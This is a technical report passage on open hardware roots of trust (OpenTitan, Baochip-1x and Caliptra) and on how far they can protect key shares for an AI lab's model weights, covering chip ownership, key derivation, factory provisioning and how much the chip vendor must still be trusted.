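Once the lab owns a locked chip, the Silicon Creator cannot choose its firmware, veto an update or unlock it for someone else. But the Silicon Creator still signs ROM_EXT, holds the RMA token and reserves some pages of flash for itself. In OpenTitan's draft, a chip that loses its owner through an error also needs the manufacturer's help to recover. Some versions of the chip may have a fixed owner and not allow transfer.

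The lab's own keys become a target instead. OpenTitan suggests keeping the owner key in an offline HSM and requiring several people to approve its use. The lab can also choose an update mode in which the unlock key cannot transfer the chip to a new owner. The application keys need the same care, because anyone who has one can sign firmware that reads the share. The lab can restrict an application key to firmware made for one chip, so a leaked test program does not run on the others.

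A lab should erase the key share before disposing of a chip. In the original specification, the chip erases the previous owner's flash and generates a new owner secret during an ownership transfer. The draft protocol includes this erasure as an option, but a note in the code marks it as unimplemented.

### Ordering chips with other root keys

A third party could in principle replace the Silicon Creator's boot keys with its own. The factory writes the root keys into OTP memory, so it can give each product version a different set. OpenTitan lists this as one purpose of the design, and describes owners who act as "effective Silicon Creators". A lab in that role would sign ROM_EXT itself, and the Silicon Creator would lose its main remaining power over a stored share. The specification also allows an owner's certificate authority to issue the first identity certificate.

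No minimum order or price for such a version appears to be public. New keys need no new masks (the templates that print the circuit), so the factory could load them into a small part of an ordinary batch. But manufacturers usually reserve special versions for large customers, and a lab might need only a few dozen chips. Google also mentions manufacturing the design independently. That means paying for a full set of masks, licensing the closed parts and producing thousands of chips at a time, which makes no sense for key shares alone.

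A lab that used custom root keys would have to maintain ROM_EXT and fix its bugs. An insider with access to the lab's signing keys would also control every updatable layer of the chip. If the same people signed the firmware of the lab's other holders, they could compromise several holders at once. Most labs would do better to start with a standard chip in the PROD_END state and take ownership of it.

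### Checking the silicon against the source

A buyer cannot reproduce an Earl Grey chip from the public RTL, even in theory. According to OpenTitan, the Silicon Creator builds a secret constant into the gates before fabrication, which the chip mixes into its root key. The production circuit must therefore differ slightly from the published one. An auditor with Nuvoton's layout files and a confidentiality agreement could use standard engineering tools to compare the layout with the RTL and account for the differences, but the public cannot.

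Firmware is easier to check. A lab can compile the published ROM and ROM_EXT code and compare their hashes with those in the chip's certificate, if it has the exact release and the build is reproducible. This would reveal wrong or altered firmware if the chip's hardware is genuine, but it would not reveal altered hardware.

To check the hardware, the lab can have a specialist strip a chip layer by layer and photograph it under an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so the lab can check only a sample. If someone altered the masks, every chip made from them has the change, so inspecting one could reveal it. Swapped chips are harder to find. If an attacker slips 3 altered chips into a batch of 1,000, a random sample of 20 has only a 6% chance of including at least one. If the lab instead buys 40 chips, of which 3 are altered, and destroys 20 at random, the chance rises to 88%. Detection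 is this likely only if the images reveal the change whenever an altered chip is sampled, and nobody outside Nuvoton has the layout to compare them with.

Silicon is partly transparent to infrared light, so a chip can be inspected without damaging it. Huang calls this method IRIS, for infrared in-situ inspection. An attacker might hide malicious code in extra memory that does not appear in the source. bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* explains that even a simple home setup is enough to count the memory blocks, and the count should match the RTL. At 22 nm the method cannot resolve individual memory cells, so a change to a few gates could easily go undetected.

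Large buyers have the same problem. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a January 2026 event at a US standards institute, where speakers from Google and Microsoft said that cloud providers must verify their security hardware and cannot do so alone. An IBM speaker described a way to detect tampering during fabrication without damaging the chips. It uses data from the production line, so a buyer would need the foundry's cooperation.

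Certification would provide some outside evidence, since an independent laboratory tests the finished chip, including its closed parts. Antmicro says Nuvoton is aiming for FIPS 140-3 at level 1, with level 3 for physical security, and for a Common Criteria certificate. Huang argues that Common Criteria puts open designs at a disadvantage, because evaluators lower the score when published source code makes a flaw easier to find.

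### Baochip-1x, a chip that is open in different places

Huang's own chip, the Baochip-1x, shows that a maker can reveal more about the silicon. TSMC makes it in Taiwan on a 22 nm process. It has a 350 MHz RISC-V processor, and its 4 MiB of resistive memory and 2 MiB of RAM provide far more room for release firmware than Earl Grey has. According to Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*, the chip's package leaves the silicon accessible to infrared inspection.

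Huang could afford the chip only by sharing silicon with the company Crossbar, which was designing a security chip and let Huang add processors in unused space. One set of masks therefore serves two products. In the *Baochip-1x* post, Huang expected two wafers to provide a few thousand chips. By August 2026 the numbers were larger. *Хакеры на DEF CON бесплатно получат 27 тысяч железных ключей безопасности* (Antipov, 2026), an article about the chip, reported that visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON would receive 27,000 security keys.

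Baochip-1x is only "mostly open", because its internal bus, USB circuit, clock and voltage circuits and pads are closed. bunniestudios describes these parts as effectively wires, since data should come out of them as it went in, but concedes that this cannot rule out a back door. The closed bus is a serious gap for a key share, which may travel over it unencrypted. The chip also contains the closed Arm processor that Crossbar wanted for its own version, and a buyer has to trust that it stays off.

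The published code has helped outsiders find a possible weakness. One reader commented that the AES block seemed to use an old form of masking, a technique that hides secrets from power measurements. Researchers had broken that form by 2005. Huang had not reviewed the block and could not vouch for its resistance. Crossbar has since published a defense of its design choices. The same reader cited OpenTitan's AES block as the better model.

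For a key share, OpenTitan's stronger cryptographic hardware and its ownership controls probably matter more than a known foundry. A lab could also use both an OpenTitan chip and a Baochip, since they have different processors and boot code. However, TSMC makes both the Baochip and AMD's server processors, and a lab cannot tell whether TSMC also makes the OpenTitan chip until Nuvoton names its foundry.

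## Caliptra: what an open root of trust inside a data-center chip does

An OpenTitan chip is a separate part that a lab can buy and take ownership of. Caliptra is a specification, RTL, boot ROM and firmware for a small block that companies build into their own processors, graphics chips, network cards and drives. The block gives the larger chip an identity, records which firmware the chip boots and signs statements about it. A lab whose servers contain Caliptra gets an open root of trust without adding hardware. However, Caliptra's designers left out most of what a key-share holder needs.

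### Founders, versions and size

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra in 2022 at the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-center hardware. That December the project joined CHIPS Alliance, the Linux Foundation's hardware consortium (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). Anyone can contribute to the design or build it into a chip for free. According to a CHIPS Alliance presentation, the four founders make up the technical committee, which decides major questions by a three-quarters vote and controls the trademark. If each founder has one vote, three must agree, so no single company can force or block a major decision.

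A company that wants to use the Caliptra name for the full subsystem must use the subsystem's main parts unchanged. Chips from competing vendors can therefore contain the same logic. Outsiders then have one design to study instead of many, but a flaw in it could affect several vendors' chips at once.

According to the same presentation, version 1.0 dates from February 2024 and provided identity, measurement and attestation. Version 2.0 followed in April 2025 with quantum-resistant signatures, cryptographic services for the rest of the chip and a larger role in booting it. Version 2.1, which CHIPS Alliance (2025) released that October, added the quantum-resistant key exchange ML-KEM and a system for managing the keys of encrypted drives. The newest version, 2.2, can receive firmware over USB, and lowRISC, Google and Microsoft have helped widen its tests, according to the program CHIPS Alliance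 (2026) published for an October summit.

*Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) reports that the complete subsystem has 1,640,145 logic gates. About 62% are cryptographic hardware. The largest part is Adams Bridge, which runs the quantum-resistant algorithms and takes up almost a third of the total. The two RISC-V processors account for 15%. Caliptra has 585 KB of working memory, more than four times as much as Earl Grey. Even so, CHIPS Alliance expects Caliptra to cover less than a square millimetre of a large chip.

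### Passive mode and subsystem mode

In passive mode, the only mode in versions 1.x, Caliptra measures and attests. The larger chip's own boot code loads the firmware, checks it by whatever method the chip maker chose, and sends Caliptra the hash of each piece before running it. Caliptra cannot stop bad firmware from running, and it depends on the boot code to report the right hashes. CHIPS Alliance's table of threats lists false reports from the larger chip but gives no countermeasure.

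Version 2.0 introduced subsystem mode, in which Caliptra also controls secure boot, updates and recovery. This mode adds a second processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), which runs the chip maker's own firmware. It also adds a controller for the fuses, the permanent memory that stores the chip's secrets. A chip in subsystem mode starts like this:

1. The MCU and Caliptra start from their ROMs. Caliptra's hardware reads the secret fuses directly, and the MCU passes on the other settings.
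2. Caliptra's ROM tests the cryptographic hardware and derives the chip's identity keys.
3. The server's management controller, a small computer that looks after the board, sends Caliptra its firmware. The ROM checks the chip maker's and the owner's signatures, makes sure that the version isn't too old, and starts the firmware.
4. Caliptra receives a manifest, which is a signed list of hashes for the chip's other firmware, and checks its signatures.
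5. Caliptra receives the MCU's firmware and writes it to memory that the MCU cannot use yet. If the hash matches the manifest, Caliptra sets a bit that lets the MCU run the code.
6. The MCU fetches the remaining firmware, and Caliptra checks each piece against the manifest before approving it.

The MCU therefore cannot run updatable firmware that Caliptra has not checked. The rest of the chip has the same protection only if the maker has correctly wired Caliptra's approval signals into its own circuits. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's processor sits idle after boot until another part of the chip sends it a request.

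### From the device secret to the signing keys

Caliptra derives its keys by the DICE scheme. The fuses hold an encrypted 512-bit seed, which the chip maker's factory generates or loads. At each cold boot (a start from power-off), the hardware decrypts the seed to get the UDS, the unique device secret. Each later step mixes something new into the previous secret. In simplified form, with f as a keyed one-way function:

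1. IDevID secret = f(UDS)
2. LDevID secret = f(IDevID secret; owner's random value)
3. FMC secret = f(LDevID secret; hash of the FMC, security state, owner's public key)
4. Runtime secret = f(FMC secret; hash of the runtime firmware)

The FMC, or first mutable code, is the first piece of Caliptra's firmware that can change after manufacture. It starts the runtime firmware, which answers requests from the rest of the chip.

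Each of the four secrets produces a signing key. The IDevID key is the chip's permanent identity, and the chip maker certifies it. The LDevID key is a local identity that the owner can renew by writing a random value into one of two fuse slots. The FMC alias key and the runtime alias key identify the running firmware. Each key signs the certificate for the next one. The runtime alias key signs certificates for leaf keys, which Caliptra derives and uses on behalf of other parts of the chip.

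The FMC passes the runtime secret to the runtime firmware but withholds its own secret and key. A bug in the runtime firmware can therefore expose the runtime alias key, but not the keys above it.

Since version 2.0, each step has produced two key pairs, and Caliptra signs with both. One is for the elliptic curve P-384 and the other is for ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of the quantum-resistant signature standard. Someone with a quantum computer that breaks P-384 still couldn't forge the ML-DSA signature, but this helps only if the verifier checks both. The ML-DSA keys and signatures in the five certificates from IDevID to leaf take up about 36 KB, compared with about 1 KB for P-384. Earl Grey's cryptographic library does not yet support ML-DSA, so an OpenTitan share holder would have to rely on the P-384 signatures.

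A change to the chip alters every key from the point where it enters the chain:

| What changes | Keys that change |
|---|---|
| The chip maker's other firmware | The leaf keys that depend on its measurements |
| Caliptra's runtime firmware | The runtime alias key and the leaf keys |
| The FMC or the owner's public key | The FMC alias key and all keys after it |
| The owner's random value | The LDevID key and all keys after it |
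| Someone switches on debug access | All keys, because the hardware replaces the UDS with a publicly known value |

If an attacker installs altered runtime firmware, the IDevID, LDevID and FMC alias keys stay the same. The altered code gets a different runtime alias key, and the FMC puts the code's hash into that key's certificate. A share holder that compares this hash with its list of approved versions would reject the chip.

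Caliptra's runtime firmware can also update without restarting the server. Suppose a chip has gone from version A to B to C since it was switched on, and B had a flaw that let an attacker in. The runtime alias key is now the one for C, whether or not B ever ran. Caliptra therefore keeps a running hash as well:

new value = hash(old value, measurement of the new firmware)

Caliptra includes a running hash of its updates in every leaf certificate. The sequence A, B, C gives a different hash from A, C, and version B cannot erase its own entry. A share holder with a log of the updates can check the hash and refuse to release its share to a chip that has run version B since its last cold boot.

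### Whether Caliptra can hold a share

Caliptra's runtime secret changes with every firmware update, so it cannot protect a stored key share the way OpenTitan's separate storage key does. CHIPS Alliance writes that Caliptra "does not seal secrets directly", although several of its functions come close to doing so.

Caliptra's key vault is a set of hardware slots that hold up to 512 bits each. The cryptographic engines can use a key in the vault, but firmware cannot read it. The vault protects keys that Caliptra derives or generates while it runs, and a cold boot clears them.

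The cryptographic commands in version 2.0 also let another part of the chip have Caliptra generate or import a key and then use it for encryption or signatures. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1* explains that Caliptra does not store these keys either. It returns each key to the caller as an encrypted 128-byte package, which the caller must send back each time it uses the key. The key that encrypts the packages changes at every reset, so a share in such a package would be usable only until the next reset.

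These commands would not support partial decryption, which requires the holder to multiply a curve point by its share. CHIPS Alliance lists five permitted uses for a packaged key in version 2.1 (HMAC, AES, ECDSA, ML-DSA and ML-KEM), and none of them allows this multiplication.

For permanent storage, CHIPS Alliance suggests an external device such as a TPM, a standard security chip found in most servers. The TPM stores the secret and releases it only if the server can sign with a particular Caliptra leaf key. That key depends on the chip's measurements, so a server with altered firmware cannot get the secret. If the secret is a key share, the TPM holds it and Caliptra only helps control its release.

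Firmware updates make this harder. If the processor's firmware has gone from A to B to C without a restart, the leaf key depends on the whole sequence. After a restart the sequence is just C, so the leaf key is different and the TPM will not release the share. Before restarting, the server therefore has to get the next leaf public key from Caliptra and have the TPM reseal the share for it. Caliptra can predict that key only for the version of its own firmware that is already running, so any update to Caliptra has to come first.

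Like Earl Grey, Caliptra also lacks the release logic. It can check a signature for another part of the chip, but the caller determines how the result is used. Caliptra also doesn't support tenant applications, which are programs a customer installs. It runs only the consortium's firmware, signed by the chip maker. CHIPS Alliance deliberately kept the scope small so that many companies could adopt the same design.

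In subsystem mode, the release program could run on the MCU instead. The MCU's development kit includes Tock, a small operating system that isolates programs from each other. The chip maker normally has to sign the manifest that approves this firmware, but it can waive that requirement and leave the decision to the owner. A cloud company that orders its own chips might be able to arrange this. A lab that rents servers would have to persuade the cloud company or the chip maker to write and maintain the program. Either way, the MCU would need permanent storage for the share.

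Microsoft co-founded Caliptra but stores keys in other hardware. Kelly describes the Azure Integrated HSM as the component that isolates keys in a dedicated vault, with deployment in all new Azure servers in 2025. Caliptra is a separate part of the same architecture, so a lab that wants to keep a key share inside an Azure server should look at the HSM first.

### Managing the keys of encrypted drives

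Caliptra does manage long-lived keys in one product, the self-encrypting drive, which encrypts everything it stores under a media key. Normally the drive's firmware handles this key, and firmware bugs can expose it. Google, Microsoft and the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm developed L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management), which is part of Caliptra 2.1. With L.O.C.K., only Caliptra can read the media key and load it into the drive's encryption engine.

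The L.O.C.K. specification from the Open Compute Project (2025) assumes a very capable attacker, who steals a drive, takes it apart and runs malicious firmware signed with the vendor's stolen key. To load a media key, Caliptra needs several other keys:

- An epoch key, which belongs to the drive. Half of it comes from a seed in the fuses. Destroying that seed makes all the data on the drive unreadable, so a data center can reuse the drive instead of shredding it.
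- A data protection key, which the owner of the data controls.
- Any number of multi-party protection keys, each of which depends on an access key held by another party.

The multi-party keys resemble key shares. An outside party can unlock its multi-party key in four steps:

1. Caliptra generates a key pair for receiving access keys, and the drive's firmware certifies the public half.
2. The outside party checks the certificates and encrypts its access key to the drive. The server passes the message on but cannot read it.
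3. Caliptra decrypts the access key and combines it with the two halves of the epoch key to unlock the multi-party key.
4. Once it has every key that the media key requires, Caliptra loads the media key into the encryption engine.

L.O.C.K. requires every party to agree, so it supports a 3-of-3 scheme but not 2-of-3. A lab could get the effect of 2-of-3 by storing three copies of the weights under different media keys, one for each pair of holders. Any two holders could unlock one copy, and no holder could unlock a copy alone. A terabyte of weights would take up three terabytes of drive space, which is affordable, but a 3-of-5 scheme would need ten copies.

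In this design, the OpenTitan chips or enclaves outside the drive hold the access keys, and Caliptra combines them. This would add useful extra protection against stolen drives. However, the outside party checks only the drive, not the server reading from it. Once unlocked, the drive decrypts the weights for any server connected to it. The lab would still need a second layer of encryption on the weights, under a split key that the holders release only to an approved server.

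L.O.C.K. also limits what compromised Caliptra firmware can do. The encryption mode AES-GCM uses the same operation to encrypt and decrypt, so the hardware cannot distinguish the two. Malicious firmware could have the hardware encrypt an already encrypted media key and get the unencrypted key back. L.O.C.K. therefore adds an inner layer of encryption in a simpler mode, where the hardware can distinguish them. The hardware always sends the result of an inner decryption to the key vault. Firmware can read a randomly generated media key when it creates the key, but not when it loads the key later.

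The access keys have less protection. Caliptra's firmware decrypts them in ordinary memory because the vault does not support all the operations needed to do so. Compromised firmware could copy an access key as it arrives. A lab should therefore use a different access key for each drive and should not use any of them as a share of the main weights key.

L.O.C.K. is still new. The specification describes it as a commitment for Google's and Microsoft's storage products. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Storage Feature Set*, the standard that lets servers use the multi-party feature, dates from April 2026. According to CHIPS Alliance, Samsung engineers planned to explain at the October summit how L.O.C.K. could meet the US government's FIPS requirements, so certification was still under way.

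### What Caliptra leaves to AMD, Intel and NVIDIA

Caliptra does not isolate workloads, create confidential virtual machines or run models. AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's confidential-computing functions for graphics chips isolate workloads, and they remain separate from Caliptra even on a chip that contains it. Kelly likewise lists Caliptra and confidential computing as different parts of Azure's hardware.

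To check both the chip's firmware and the program running on it, a share holder therefore needs evidence from both Caliptra and the confidential-computing attestation. Caliptra can show that the chip started with approved firmware, including the firmware behind the confidential-computing functions if the chip maker records the right measurements. Evidence about the customer's program has to come from AMD's or Intel's attestation, and from NVIDIA's for the graphics chip.

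Caliptra's evidence also cannot reveal a flaw in the design of those functions. A server attacked with the DDRop circuit board can be running genuine firmware throughout, so its Caliptra evidence would still be valid while the attacker forged the Intel attestation or read the rebuilt weights key.

Engineers from Marvell and Altera are working on a way for Caliptra to supply the encryption keys for a chip's memory, network links and connections to other devices. Small hardware blocks would carry the keys across the chip in encrypted form, without involving software. CHIPS Alliance announced that version 1.0 of the specification would come out at the October summit. On a chip built this way, outsiders could inspect the logic that supplies the memory keys, which is closed on today's processors. But a single flaw in Caliptra could then let an attacker both forge the chip's identity and decrypt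 its memory.

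## Who endorses a Caliptra identity, and whether that adds trust independent of the vendor

A share holder that receives evidence from a Caliptra block follows the block's certificates up to the chip's vendor. The vendor also turns the open design into silicon, oversees the creation of the first secret and signs the firmware. If AMD builds Caliptra into a server processor, the open block and AMD's closed protection for virtual machines both depend on AMD. Caliptra gives the chip's owner several ways to rely less on the vendor, but the owner still has to accept the vendor's certificate at least once.

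### How the factory creates the identity

In subsystem mode, CHIPS Alliance allows the UDS seed in a chip's fuses to come from one of three sources:

- Caliptra's random-number generator makes it inside the chip.
- A machine outside the chip, such as an HSM, makes it and loads it into the fuses.
- The factory combines a random value from inside the chip with one from outside.

Chips in passive mode follow the older 1.x procedure, in which the factory writes the seed. An outside machine is the riskiest source of the seed, because anyone who keeps a copy has half of what they need to compute the chip's secret.

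The other half is the obfuscation key, which decrypts the seed and is fixed in the RTL. Every chip of the same class has the same key, so it is only a modest obstacle to an attacker, who can buy one chip, destroy it to extract the key and use the key against all the others. CHIPS Alliance notes that the loss of one chip would not raise an alarm. It tells designers to assume that such keys have little value and will have none within "a number of quarters".

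CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes how a chip with version 2.x gets its certificate. In outline:

1. A tester on the production line unlocks the blank chip, checks that it works and writes the tokens that control its later changes of state.
2. The tester moves the chip to the manufacturing state. It writes hashes of the keys that may sign Caliptra's firmware, and starts the procedure that creates the UDS seed.
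3. Caliptra's ROM derives the IDevID key pairs, the chip's permanent identity, from the UDS. It writes a certificate request for each public key and adds an HMAC, a checksum that only someone with the right secret key can compute.
4. The tester reads out the requests and forwards them to an HSM that holds the key of the vendor's provisioning CA.
5. The HSM checks each HMAC and signs the certificates, one for P-384 and one for ML-DSA-87.
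6. The tester moves the chip to a production state. From then on it no longer exports requests for its IDevID, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Common Commands*.

The IDevID certificate is valid until the end of the year 9999, and nobody can renew the identity behind it. CHIPS Alliance recommends that the vendor run an online service that reports revoked certificates. A lab that relies on vendor certificates should find out whether its vendor runs one.

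### Cloned secrets and substituted requests

CHIPS Alliance defines a good IDevID as one that nobody can alter, impersonate, copy to another chip or extract. It acknowledges that version 1.0 does not fully achieve this by itself, and asks vendors to examine two parts of their production line.

The equipment that loads the seeds could leak them or put the same seed into several chips of one class. Those chips would all compute the same UDS and have the same identity, so an attacker who extracts the UDS from one could impersonate the others. Caliptra derives a certificate's serial number from the public key, so cloned chips would request certificates with the same serial number, and a careful provisioning CA could reject the duplicates. A dishonest factory could avoid this check by submitting one request and copying the certificate to every clone.

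The other weak point is the connection between the chip and the HSM. Someone who controls that connection could discard the chip's request and submit one for a key pair on their own computer. Each request is signed with the private key from its pair, but the signature proves only that the sender has that key. The provisioning CA would then certify an ordinary program as a genuine chip.

The HMAC in version 2.x addresses this attack, because equipment without the secret key can't produce a valid request. But the chip and the HSM must share that key, and the provisioning guide doesn't specify where the chip's copy comes from. If the vendor builds the same copy into every chip, the key has the same weakness as the obfuscation key. Version 2.x also helps against leaks and clones, because a chip that makes its own seed doesn't have to receive it from a factory machine.

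These changes protect the vendor from its production line and contractors, but they don't protect the lab from the vendor, which operates the HSM and can have it sign any certificate.

### What the vendor adds to the open design

Caliptra's specification leaves certification to the vendor, along with foundry integration, physical countermeasures, analog parts and the first tests after manufacture. The vendor therefore supplies the memories, fuses and noise source around the open logic, as a CHIPS Alliance presentation shows, and decides how well to protect them.

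The fuses matter most because they hold the seed. CHIPS Alliance wants vendors to shield them so well that an attacker has to destroy the chip to read them. If an attacker could read them without visible damage, the chip could still reach a customer while the attacker kept a copy of its identity. But the threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package, so the quality of the shielding varies by vendor.

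Factory security is also out of scope, and vendors don't have to follow the provisioning guide to use the Caliptra trademark. The name on a chip is therefore evidence about its logic, but little evidence of how the vendor handled its secrets. A lab would have to ask where the seed came from, whether the HSM checks the HMAC, and who else had access to the production line. A FIPS 140 certificate would cover some of this. CHIPS Alliance does not think Caliptra needs its own certificate, but thinks it may fall within the certification of a larger product.

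### What each firmware signature can block

Caliptra's firmware has to carry a signature from the vendor and one from the owner, which in a data center is usually the company that operates the servers. At a cold boot the ROM makes these checks, in simplified form:

1. It hashes the vendor's public keys and compares the result with the fuses. It also rejects any key that the fuses mark as revoked.
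2. If the fuses contain a hash of the owner's public keys, it compares that as well.
3. It verifies both signatures and the hashes of the code.
4. It compares the firmware's security version number with a counter in the fuses, and refuses anything older.

The vendor can always block firmware by withholding its signature. The owner can do so at boot only if the fuses hold a hash of the owner's key. Without that hash, the ROM takes the owner's key from the firmware image itself, so anyone who has a vendor-signed image and can load it onto the chip could replace the owner's signature with their own.

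Caliptra at least makes such a replacement visible. It keeps the owner's key until the next cold boot, refuses updates from any other owner until then, and includes a hash of the key in the certificate for the FMC, its first updatable code, where a share holder can check it. The provisioning guide lists the owner-hash fuses among those to write during manufacture, so a lab that wants the chip itself to refuse other owners may have to arrange this with the vendor before delivery.

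On a chip with the owner hash in place, a thief who steals only the vendor's signing key or only the owner's can't install malicious firmware. The owner can also decline an update that the vendor has approved. Although the source code is public, the owner can't repair the firmware alone, because a corrected version won't run until the vendor signs it. The owner of an OpenTitan chip, by contrast, can replace everything above ROM_EXT without the vendor's approval. If a Caliptra vendor is slow to sign a fix, the lab's main option is to stop releasing shares to those chips.

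The founders wanted the vendor to sign only the common open-source firmware. When they announced the project in 2022, Microsoft's Bryan Kelly told the newsletter SemiAnalysis that the manufacturer would ensure that only authentic code could run, and the owner would choose which authentic code to authorize. The founders did not allow proprietary versions, but the hardware does not enforce that rule, since the vendor can sign modified code with the same key. A lab that can rebuild the published firmware exactly could still detect modified firmware by its hash, but it could not detect a modified ROM, because nothing measures the ROM.

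The vendor can also use a fuse to permanently disable the version check, for instance because another chip on the board manages updates. The certificate's measurements include this setting, and a share holder should normally reject a chip with the check disabled, because an attacker could reinstall old, vulnerable firmware.

### Replacing the permanent identity with a local one

An attacker who copies a chip's UDS while the chip is on its way to the customer can impersonate it for as long as it is in use. Caliptra defends against this with field entropy, a random value from the owner that goes into the chip's local identity (LDevID). The CHIPS Alliance specification provides two 16-byte slots for this value, while the provisioning guide lists four 8-byte slots. Both total 32 bytes, and each slot can be written only once.

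Suppose an attacker has the UDS of a server that a lab has just received. The lab has the chip write a random value into an empty slot, then restarts the chip. The chip now has a new LDevID key that depends on both the UDS and the random value, so the attacker, who knows only the UDS, can't compute it. The lab records the LDevID and from then on accepts only evidence that leads back to it.

This works only if the lab records the right key. The attacker can still use the stolen IDevID key to sign a certificate for their own LDevID, and that certificate is as valid as the real one. CHIPS Alliance therefore warns owners not to treat the IDevID signature as sufficient, and requires an enrolment procedure that an attacker on the network can't intercept. For example, a technician could connect directly to the server in a locked room. After enrolment, the lab should ignore any other LDevID that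 the chip's IDevID key endorses.

Even then, the lab needs the vendor's certificate to tell a genuine chip from a counterfeit. Field entropy gives a chip a new identity but doesn't prove that the chip is genuine, because a counterfeit could also store the random value and report a new LDevID.

The protection also has gaps later in the chip's life. If the lab sends a server away for repair, someone could read both the field entropy and the UDS seed. Caliptra has no general service for revoking an LDevID, so the lab has to keep its own list of accepted devices. The slots also run out. Microsoft engineers planned to present a way for a chip to regenerate its certificate chain without a large store of fuses at the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit, according to the program CHIPS Alliance published beforehand.

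### Certificates from the owner

The owner can run a certificate authority that signs the IDevID, LDevID or FMC key of each enrolled chip, instead of keeping a list of accepted keys. Share holders then need to store only the owner's root key. This would simplify the certificate checks in an OpenTitan chip's release firmware, which otherwise needs a root key from every vendor in the fleet.

As with an OpenTitan chip, the lab's own endorsement also limits the harm from a theft at the vendor. Suppose a lab enrols 200 servers in March, and in June someone steals the vendor's provisioning key and certifies a fake chip. Share holders that trust the vendor's root accept the fake, but those that trust only the lab's root reject it. The 200 servers keep working, but the lab can no longer rely on the vendor's certificate to enrol the servers that arrive in July.

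The choice of key affects how long the owner's certificate remains useful. A certificate for the IDevID lasts as long as the chip, but it also remains valid for an attacker who has copied the UDS. One for the LDevID stops working when the owner programs new field entropy. One for the FMC key also stops working if someone changes the FMC, the owner's key or the debug state. The Open Compute Project calls this deactivation and points out that it is reversible, because restoring the old FMC also restores the old key and makes the certificate work again. To ban a vulnerable FMC version permanently, the owner must also revoke the certificate.

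Caliptra does not by itself produce a certificate request for the LDevID or FMC key, so owners have had to build their own procedures for each vendor's chips.

### Device Identity Provisioning

The Open Compute Project is writing a common procedure called Device Identity Provisioning, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom. The procedure builds on SPDM, the standard protocol a server uses to request identities and measurements from its components.

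SPDM already has a command for certificate requests. The response carries only a signature by the key that wants the certificate, so it doesn't prove which device sent it, the same weakness that let an attacker substitute requests on a Caliptra 1.0 production line. The Open Compute Project's draft puts the request into a signed envelope:

1. The owner's enrolment server names one of the device's keys and sends a 32-byte random number.
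2. The device returns the certificate request together with that number and a list of what the key depends on, such as field entropy or the FMC.
3. An attestation key signs the whole message. Its own certificates lead up to the vendor, or to an owner who has already enrolled the device.
4. The server checks the signature and issues a certificate, which the device stores in a slot of its own beside the vendor's.

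A device can hold certificates from several parties, and whoever requests evidence chooses which one to use. This could help a lab that rents its servers. The cloud company might certify the LDevID, while the lab certifies the FMC key. If the cloud company then changed its owner key or loaded a different FMC, the lab's certificate would stop working, so the lab's share holders would reject the server.

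The owner still has to rely on the vendor once, when issuing a new device its first owner certificate. At that point, only the vendor's certificates back the envelope's signature. The draft says that issuing an owner certificate "necessarily involves relying on the trustworthiness of the vendor's PKI" (its system of keys and certificates). Later requests can use the owner's certificate instead. The draft also lets the owner consider other signs that a device is genuine, which could include delivery records or physical inspection.

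Parts of the specification are still missing, including the section on confidential computing. CHIPS Alliance wrote in August 2026 that early adopters could already use the procedure through vendor-defined messages, that SPDM 1.5 would likely include it, and that Caliptra would probably adopt it. According to CHIPS Alliance documentation, software for Caliptra's companion processor, the MCU, already supports the enveloped request, though the common command set makes exporting one optional for a chip.

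Owner certificates cover only the Caliptra block and the firmware it measures. A key-share holder that trusts only the lab's root for Caliptra must still trust AMD's or Intel's root for evidence about the program in a confidential virtual machine.

### Which chips contain Caliptra

Axiado, a small company, makes the clearest statement of any vendor. It says that the AX2000 and AX3000, the security processors it sells for managing and protecting servers, implement the passive profile of Caliptra 1.0. It announced the integration before an October 2023 demonstration.

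Axiado's chip also surrounds the open Caliptra block with closed hardware. A proprietary module called the Secure Vault supplies Caliptra's fuses and working memory, loads its firmware and is the only part of the chip that can send it commands. Caliptra measures the Secure Vault's firmware, but the Secure Vault has access to the circuit that Caliptra's device secret relies on. This circuit, a physically unclonable function, turns tiny manufacturing differences into a value unique to each chip. Customers can also configure the chip to bypass Caliptra, so a lab would have to check that the evidence it receives comes from the open block.

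ASPEED's AST2700 is more widely relevant because ASPEED makes the controllers that manage server boards. ASPEED's *Server Management* describes the chip as the first such controller on a 12 nm process, and ServeTheHome reports that it adds root-of-trust features with Caliptra. Neither source makes clear which Caliptra version or mode the chip uses.

Companies have made only general commitments to use Caliptra in the chips that run AI models. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that Google and Microsoft aimed to have Caliptra in their own silicon in 2024, with AMD following soon after. It expected the two cloud companies to require Caliptra from their suppliers. The July 2025 edition of the specification (CHIPS Alliance) still describes Caliptra as a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's cloud chips and AMD's server chips, meaning the companies plan to include it, but names no product.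 *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, mentions "broad adoption" but doesn't name a chip either. Menting (2025) wrote in *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* that no vendor had announced a product line, which overlooks Axiado but is true of the large companies. Menting expected adoption to speed up in 2026.

By early December 2026, none of the four founders appeared to have publicly named a shipping processor or accelerator that contains Caliptra. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice*, which covers the launch of AMD's latest server processor, lists an "enhanced root of trust" with post-quantum algorithms and 4,096-bit RSA. Caliptra could account for the post-quantum algorithms, but it does not use RSA to check its firmware, so at least some of Venice's root of trust is probably AMD's own design. Axiado has demonstrated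 its chip exchanging attestation messages with earlier AMD servers, but any processor that supports SPDM can exchange such messages, with or without Caliptra.

NVIDIA discloses even less. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Launches BlueField-4 DPU* reports that its newest network processor has a hardware root of trust and SPDM attestation, but both are possible without Caliptra. According to Menting, NVIDIA has a proprietary root of trust for each family of its graphics and network chips and wants to remain free to use either those or Caliptra. A lab that plans to rely on Caliptra in an accelerator should get the version, the mode and the provisioning method from the vendor in writing.

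### How much independence this buys

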